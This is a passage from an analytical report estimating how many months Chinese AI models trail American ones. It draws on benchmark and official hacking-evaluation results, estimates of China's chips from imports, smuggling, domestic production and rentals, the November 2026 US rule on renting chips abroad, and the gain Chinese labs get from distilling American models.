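| Epoch AI | ECI | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 |
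| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The official evaluation of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), did not estimate how many months the model trails American ones. It tested only K3's hacking skills and describes its results as preliminary. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

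In the other test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

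K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which performed like a February model on narrow tasks. On ExploitBench, it did worse than GPT-5.5, an April model, had done in CAISI's tests. That would put K3 roughly three to five months behind on this kind of task. But its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so the official interval around it is wide.

The 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's AI Index comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader's rating was about 1,500, then 2.7 percent was about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answers roughly 56 percent of the time. That is good evidence that many users would barely notice the difference in an ordinary chat, but poor evidence about long research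 tasks or cyberattacks. Stanford's percentage also can't be converted into months without a history of the ratings.

An index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, shows a larger gap. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In July, K3 had ranked just behind two American models. The American models improved a great deal between July and November, but Artificial Analysis also changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The two results therefore don't show how fast the gap grew.

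Tom's Hardware projects a nine-month lag, starting from Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models and assuming that new obstacles to distillation will slow Chinese labs further. CAISI measured a similar lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that figure is for one model and dates from April, before those obstacles.

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index also gave 58 percent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. The ECI depends less on hand-picked weights, but it still depends on which benchmarks exist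 and which models have been tested on them.

Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The Next Web (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called the model as good as those then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks after he had put the American lead at six to nine months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 93. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2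 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8, 78 for GPT-5.5 and 80 for Mythos Preview.

Tuning probably explains only part of that contrast. Every strong model scores above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, so the benchmark would barely distinguish them even if no lab had tuned for it. American labs tune too, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, subtle tuning is standard across the industry and many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. The gap between public and private test scores is evidence that Chinese labs tune more, or gain less general ability from tuning.

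Chinese models also have uneven skills. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research. But it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A single score averages over such differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to fix this by splitting ability into four categories: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. For pacing, the most useful gaps to measure separately would be those in hacking and automated AI research.

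### Models that outsiders can't test

A model can't count towards the lead until outsiders know about it, and usually doesn't until enough people have tested it. Anthropic's own staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The delay was longer for o3, which, according to Epoch's data, OpenAI first presented on 20 December 2024 but didn't release until 16 April 2025. If o3 is dated from its presentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed it by more than 11 months instead of 7.5. That may overstate the gap, because OpenAI could have improved o3 before releasing it.

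In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close to the frontier mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models for fear that regulators would restrict them. The wide American lead in November is consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary progress. scaling01 also thinks that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true gap.

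American labs may not always wait longer than Chinese labs to release their models. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor argues that Beijing could easily hide a frontier model among the many systems Chinese companies are training and running, though this would be harder without the country's few star researchers. If Chinese labs began keeping their best models secret, public tests could overstate the American lead instead of understating it.

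In most general measurements, Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months. The upper half of that range is more believable for the best models inside the labs, because private tests and unreleased American models both point to a longer American lead. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

### A Chinese Mythos by the end of 2026?

Few forecasts of when China will catch up can be checked yet. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index to the day it would reach zero. That day has passed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind in November. A trend line fitted to a few releases can fail as soon as the leader makes rapid progress for a few months.

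Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, was more modest, telling Elon Musk on X in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk wrote in July that he might be off by a few months, but that K3 showed China was getting close. The trends that scaling01 fitted that month pointed to 23 December for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai, with ranges from autumn 2026 to spring 2027.

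As of 5 December, general tests don't show that the prediction has come true, but it has a few weeks left. A Chinese model may be closest in hacking, the skill Mythos became known for. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from Epoch's mid-October report gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from an earlier release date would put GLM-5.3 short of Mythos Preview's level. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on one hacking test, up from 33 percent for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Neither result compares a Chinese model directly with Mythos Preview across a range of tasks, which would be needed to settle the question.

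If a Chinese lab matches Mythos Preview on 31 December, that will be almost nine months after the model was announced and ten months after Anthropic's staff first had access. Tang could be right about the date, and the American lead would still be longer than Epoch's seven-month average.

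## How much computing power China has and can get

Outsiders can test Chinese models, but they have to infer how many chips Chinese labs have for building the next ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. A companion article estimated how many chips China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same number.

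### One unit for many kinds of chip

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both convert chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak speed of the chip}}{\text{peak speed of an H100}}$$

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.77, so a lab with 1,000 of them has 770 H100-equivalents.

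Peak speed is a reasonable guide to training, in which chips do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data they load. Inference is often limited instead by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic and fast memory. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, but according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add 224,000 H100-equivalents to the count. If each one counted as a full H100, the total for China's legal imports would nearly quadruple.

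Epoch AI projects that if Huawei could get fast memory only from Chinese suppliers, its 2028 output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's by processing speed and 3.2 percent by memory bandwidth. Growth rates also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The counts below use peak speed, so they are a better guide to how fast China could train models than to how many people it could serve, and they don't account for losses from poor software and broken chips.

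### Counting the chips by source

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | China's share of early A100 sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Smuggling that nobody detects |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Conversion rates and unit counts |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | What cloud companies sell to Chinese customers |
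| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

These are ChinaTalk's figures. The range for the total is the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so the range is too wide if their errors are independent. But ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten, which suggests it doesn't fully trust the ranges for the individual sources.

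Legal imports are the easiest part to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales and Nvidia made most of these chips specifically for China. American policy could change this part of the count quickly. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those exports would more than double the total in the table. The Council estimates that China couldn't make that much compute itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. ChinaTalk left out pending H200 orders because regulators hadn't settled them.

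Estimates of chip smuggling start from known cases. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from them to a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that figure and ran 200,000 simulations for 2025, drawing each unknown at random from a plausible range. The median was 240,000 H100-equivalents, and it rose to 312,000 after American prosecutors announced one large case.

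Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) arrives at a higher total of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of the same flow:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Epoch added up public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody has reported, which gave a median of 530,000.
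- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each one handled, and got about 700,000.

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the chips allegedly smuggled, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. But the biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10 to 80 percent. Before any other adjustment, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 percent were detected, or 2.8 million if 10 percent were.

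Epoch and ChinaTalk disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many (466,000 and 378,000, respectively). Epoch thinks more of them were B200s. Trade records provide a rough check on the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

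Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese chips, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon supply most of the rest. ChinaTalk took many of these numbers from company reports, and it is unclear whether the chips reach their advertised speeds. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a speech in which the Chinese government claimed 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for all chips inside China, but if it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.8 million.

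Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk added up known and reported data centres, chiefly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set much wider bounds. The upper bound is about 9 million H100-equivalents, which assumes that Chinese companies rented every chip commercially available to rent. King reached it by starting with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and removing, among other things, the chips that American frontier labs use. Press reports of actual rentals support about 670,000, which King considers likelier.

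Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese labs from using the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted that they could, because data sent over long distances is delayed. But the constant exchange of data during training is between the chips, which can all be in one data centre wherever their users are. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company trains its models on rented compute and prefers foreign providers.

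### What satellites show at Horinger

A large training run needs many chips working together, and national totals don't show how many chips are in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates this for a Huawei data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images and company disclosures. Epoch estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, infers from that how much power the chips draw, and converts the power into compute using the efficiency of the chips that were probably available. It treats a building as operational when the images show signs such as spinning fans on the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

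By this method, Horinger grew from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch expects 104,000 by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. The conversion needs many assumptions. For example, the last building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, and Epoch assumes they will be Ascend 950DTs, each worth about half an H100. Racks in the area are reportedly about 76 percent full, so Epoch counts the building as around 37,000 H100-equivalents.

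Horinger's current capacity of 81,000 is 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which implies almost 1.2 million for Colossus 2. That one American site therefore has more compute than all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's spring count. China may have larger sites than Horinger, but the comparison is consistent with the evidence that China's chips are scattered.

### How China makes an AI chip

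Without American permission, China can add chips only as fast as its own industry can make them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would nearly double the stock of Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, but it would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

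**Chip design.** Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, does 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. It also counts as fewer H100-equivalents than Huawei's 910C from 2025, partly because Huawei cut the area of the chip's processing silicon by about 40 percent.

**Manufacturing.** Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. A larger share of SMIC's chips are also faulty. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports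 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

Large chips suffer most. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of working pieces is

$$Y = e^{-dA}$$

where *A* is the area of each piece and *d* is the density of defects. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre pieces working. The two processing pieces in a 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and those in a 950 about 400. In this example, 18 percent of the larger pieces would work and 35 percent of the smaller ones. SMIC's true figures may be better, but the advantage of a smaller design is clear. TSMC had also made many of the pieces in the 910C, and Huawei can no longer rely on that supply.

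**Memory.** The scarcest part of AI chips in China is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips on top of one another. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Epoch estimates that just 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that isn't HBM, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

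CXMT plans to expand quickly. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis expect the silicon wafers it devotes to HBM to rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch projects how far Nvidia would be ahead if Huawei used only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
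| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The last row is roughly the product of the other two. China's memory shortage eases greatly, but Nvidia's total advantage only halves because its chips improve so much. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, because Chinese HBM would mostly replace the foreign memory Huawei had used up.

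The projection is deliberately narrow, and Huawei could exceed it by continuing to build chips with slower memory, as it did for half of its 2026 output, although its roadmap includes no such chips. Huawei could also smuggle in HBM. But even if it smuggled ten times as much as China supplied to it in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is several times China's whole stock today but less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. China's chip industry could therefore be much larger at the end of a slowdown that lasted until 2030 than at the end of one that lasted until 2027.

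**Packaging.** Manufacturers then join the processing pieces and the memory into a single unit. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's process will improve by only about 20 percent in that time. Most of the gain has to come from fitting more silicon into each package, but a single fault can ruin the whole package. China has decades of experience in this work and can still buy much of the equipment. Huawei also has a more ambitious plan to stack processing layers vertically, but this won't reach its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to do the same with denser silicon in 2028.

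**Systems and software.** Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 at full speed. Traffic between distant chips in the Huawei system passes through shared connections, so performance depends on software that keeps most communication between nearby chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and Blablová and Rahman report developers' complaints about bugs, crashes and poor documentation. If more Chinese labs have to use CANN, Huawei will learn about its faults sooner, and Epoch thinks this could improve performance faster than the chips' specifications suggest.

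### Claims of training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips in 2025 showed how much the software mattered. It delayed a model after failing to train it on the chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Since then, Chinese companies have made stronger claims. According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Tech Buzz China checked this four-to-one ratio against engineering estimates and found it reasonable for inference, where one Nvidia GB300 matches about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. For training, one GB300 matches eight to ten,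 so DeepSeek's allocation would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

Those chips could probably handle DeepSeek's current users and much of its post-training, the later stage in which a lab refines a model for particular tasks. A lot of post-training consists of having a model generate answers and scoring them, so it resembles inference. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of its V4 model. Nothing in the leak or the public statements shows that DeepSeek used them for pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities and needs the most compute.

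Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, offers better evidence. It said in June 2026 that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the work. A standard approximation for the number of operations in training is

$$6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

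With Meituan's 35 trillion tokens, this gives about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 older Huawei chips would need about 33 days to perform that many, so the claim is feasible. Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how much of it was lost to failures. In third-party tests, LongCat performs level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

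A model on the scale of Kimi K3 would need a little more than twice as much pretraining. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish that run in about 49 days, with a plausible range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. The final run may use only a fifth or less of the compute a lab needs to develop a model, because the lab runs experiments first. A K3-scale programme on Chinese hardware would therefore need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Huawei should make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so a single lab would need roughly a sixth to a third of them.

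China can probably train a K3-class model on its own chips if it is willing to concentrate them and wait, but no Chinese lab is known to have done so. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

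### The November 2026 curbs on rented chips

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad, which earlier export controls had allowed. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

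The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres and to compute sold through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips already in place, because a foreign data centre that later starts to provide restricted access needs authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for American-headquartered companies that report monthly.

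The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This could matter for ByteDance, which runs TikTok and whose cluster in Malaysia was the biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. If China lost access to every rented chip, its total in that estimate would fall by more than a third, from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. The actual loss should be smaller because of the exemption, the licences and smaller rentals.

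Tom's Hardware attributed a delay at Zhipu (Z.ai) to reduced access to chips. The underlying Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, is more cautious. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. A source said the delay so far was partly due to American labs' better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule, only a week old at the time, could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing, smaller model.

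Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on. If it loses all foreign compute, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The company has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe, but the new rule applies there too. The forecasts come from anonymous sources and are for a complete loss of access, so they are closer to a worst case than a prediction. Companies that want the rule relaxed also have some reason to stress the damage. If the forecasts are right, though, the rule could slow Moonshot's releases as much as any American slowdown under discussion would slow American releases.

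The rule has left some chips without customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported surplus capacity in Asian data centres that had served Chinese customers. That surplus is outside China, and the rule keeps Chinese companies from using it. Idle chips inside China would be more useful to Moonshot and Zhipu, but there is little sign of a large reserve that they could train on. Reuters' source said that the compute available in China couldn't make up Moonshot's shortfall. The partly empty racks at Horinger provide spare space and power, which help only if someone has chips to install. Some chips in China probably are idle or do work of little value, but they belong to dozens of companies, come from many designers, and use software and networks too different for a lab to combine them easily into one training cluster.

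### The 16-fold American advantage

The most quoted comparison gives the United States 16 times as much compute as China. 80,000 Hours applies this figure to the two countries, but ChinaTalk applies it to their leading labs. Other ways of counting give very different ratios.

| What the ratio compares | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Location of all AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 7 to 1 |
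| The same, with a million rented H100-equivalents added for China | About 5 to 1 |
| Ownership, projected for 2026 (King) | More than 20 to 1 |
| New production in 2026, Nvidia to Huawei (Epoch AI) | About 25 to 1 |

For the first row, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The US-to-China ratio is higher when measured by ownership because American companies also own many chips in other countries, including some they rent to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that ownership doesn't show who uses the chips, since most frontier labs don't own the chips they train on.

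Estimates of the US lead over China in computing power can go out of date within a year, because Nvidia's projected output for 2026 exceeds all the AI compute sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. If the United States gets 72 percent of that output and China gets all of Huawei's, a US-to-China ratio of 7 to 1 at the end of 2025 would rise to nearly 11 to 1 at the end of 2026. This calculation leaves out Google's chips, smuggling and Huawei's Chinese rivals.

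Smuggled chips could move the ratio almost as far in the other direction. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise that to nearly 1.9 million, which would lower a ratio of 16 to 1 that ignored smuggling to about 10 to 1. Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership data only on 30 April 2026, so older ratios based on that data leave them out. Two weeks earlier, it had corrected an error that inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

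A ratio of 16 to 1 is therefore plausible for the chips that each country's companies owned in late 2026, but probably too high for all the chips that Chinese labs could use before the November rule. Most defensible ways of counting would give a ratio between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1. The low end becomes less likely if the rule works. The American advantage in training is larger than any of these ratios, because Huawei's chips lose more of their peak speed during training than Nvidia's do.

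The ratio between leading labs matters more for pacing, and it is even harder to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between research, cloud customers and other products. If DeepMind had 16 times as much as a leading Chinese lab, that lab would have had between about 60,000 and 160,000. Either figure is believable, given that Horinger has 81,000. But a Chinese lab with 160,000 could run far more experiments than one with 60,000, and it would be much better able to keep making progress if American labs gave it less to copy.

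## How much Chinese labs gain from following American ones

Copying is the usual explanation for how Chinese labs stay so close with so few chips. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months, yet the leading American labs may have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That much compute should give them a longer lead. Either compute matters less than most labs believe, or Chinese labs make up for having less of it in some other way.

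The most quoted figure for this gain comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the shortage of compute alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind American ones, and that distillation makes up about half of that gap.

### The 13-month estimate

As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP starts from the 16-fold ratio between leading labs, which already includes the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. It then converts the ratio into time, using the past relation between compute and capability. Each doubling of compute buys a roughly equal step in capability, so the number of doublings is what counts. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months each:

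$$\text{lead from compute alone} = 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

*R* is the American labs' compute divided by the Chinese labs'. IFP estimates the gain from distillation at 6.5 months, which is two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, very close to the measured gap. But that agreement depends on the compute ratio, and defensible chip counts range from about 5 to 1 to 20 to 1. The table keeps IFP's 3.25 months per doubling and shows, for each ratio, how much of the lead expected from compute is missing from the measured gap. The last column adds the two months that ChinaTalk allows for models that American labs hold back.

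| Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone (months) | Missing if the true lead is 7 months | Missing if the true lead is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 to 1 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

If the compute ratio is 5 to 1, there is hardly a puzzle, but that ratio compares whole countries, and the ratio between leading labs is probably higher. The last column is more of a problem for ChinaTalk, which accepts both the longer true lead and a gain from following of at least 6.5 months. Together these imply that Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind if they gained nothing from following, so each doubling of compute would have to account for nearly four months of the gap.

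The policy report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, which IFP also published, uses different numbers. In it, IFP gives a compute ratio of about 10 to 1 and a lead of about eight months, and expects that stopping distillation could add about seven more. A tenfold compute advantage would then give a lead of 15 months, or 4.5 months per doubling. The two figures for distillation nearly match, but the report attributes its seven months to "a US industry estimate", and American AI companies want Washington to act against distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. The published estimates of distillation's effect therefore range from about three to seven months, and they may not be independent.

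### What one model can learn from another

A lab that distils another model can target particular skills by choosing its prompts, as CNAS (2026) notes. Many developers openly distil their own models to make smaller versions. The American complaint is about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a competing model on another model's outputs without permission.

Distillation saves compute because American labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which most of a model's attempts at a problem may fail. Such techniques use more than half of American companies' computing resources, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A lab that distils the finished model gets the successful solutions without spending compute on the failed attempts.

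IFP calibrated its estimate on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek distilled R1 by training smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. One of these models improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a popular mathematics test. Anson Ho examined the experiments in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) and found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems.

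The size of the student matters a great deal:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the two harder tests, so the MATH result alone understates how much performance is lost in distillation.

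A lab therefore needs its own compute to benefit. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the student model's ability depends on both how many outputs are collected and how much compute is available to train on them, and IFP argues that chip controls reduce what Chinese labs can gain from American models. This complicates the arithmetic above, which treats compute and distillation as separate amounts. If Chinese labs lost half their chips, they would probably lose some of the 6.5 months as well.

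Estimates based on R1 are also likely to overstate how much Chinese labs gain from copying American models. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, could read all its reasoning and could generate as many examples as it liked. The student models started out far weaker than the teacher, and the tests had definite answers. A Chinese lab that copies Claude has less complete material to train on and starts from a model that is already good.

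Ho looked for broader evidence and found it patchy. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models, which Ho treats as distilled from larger ones, provide another hint. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the small models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge.

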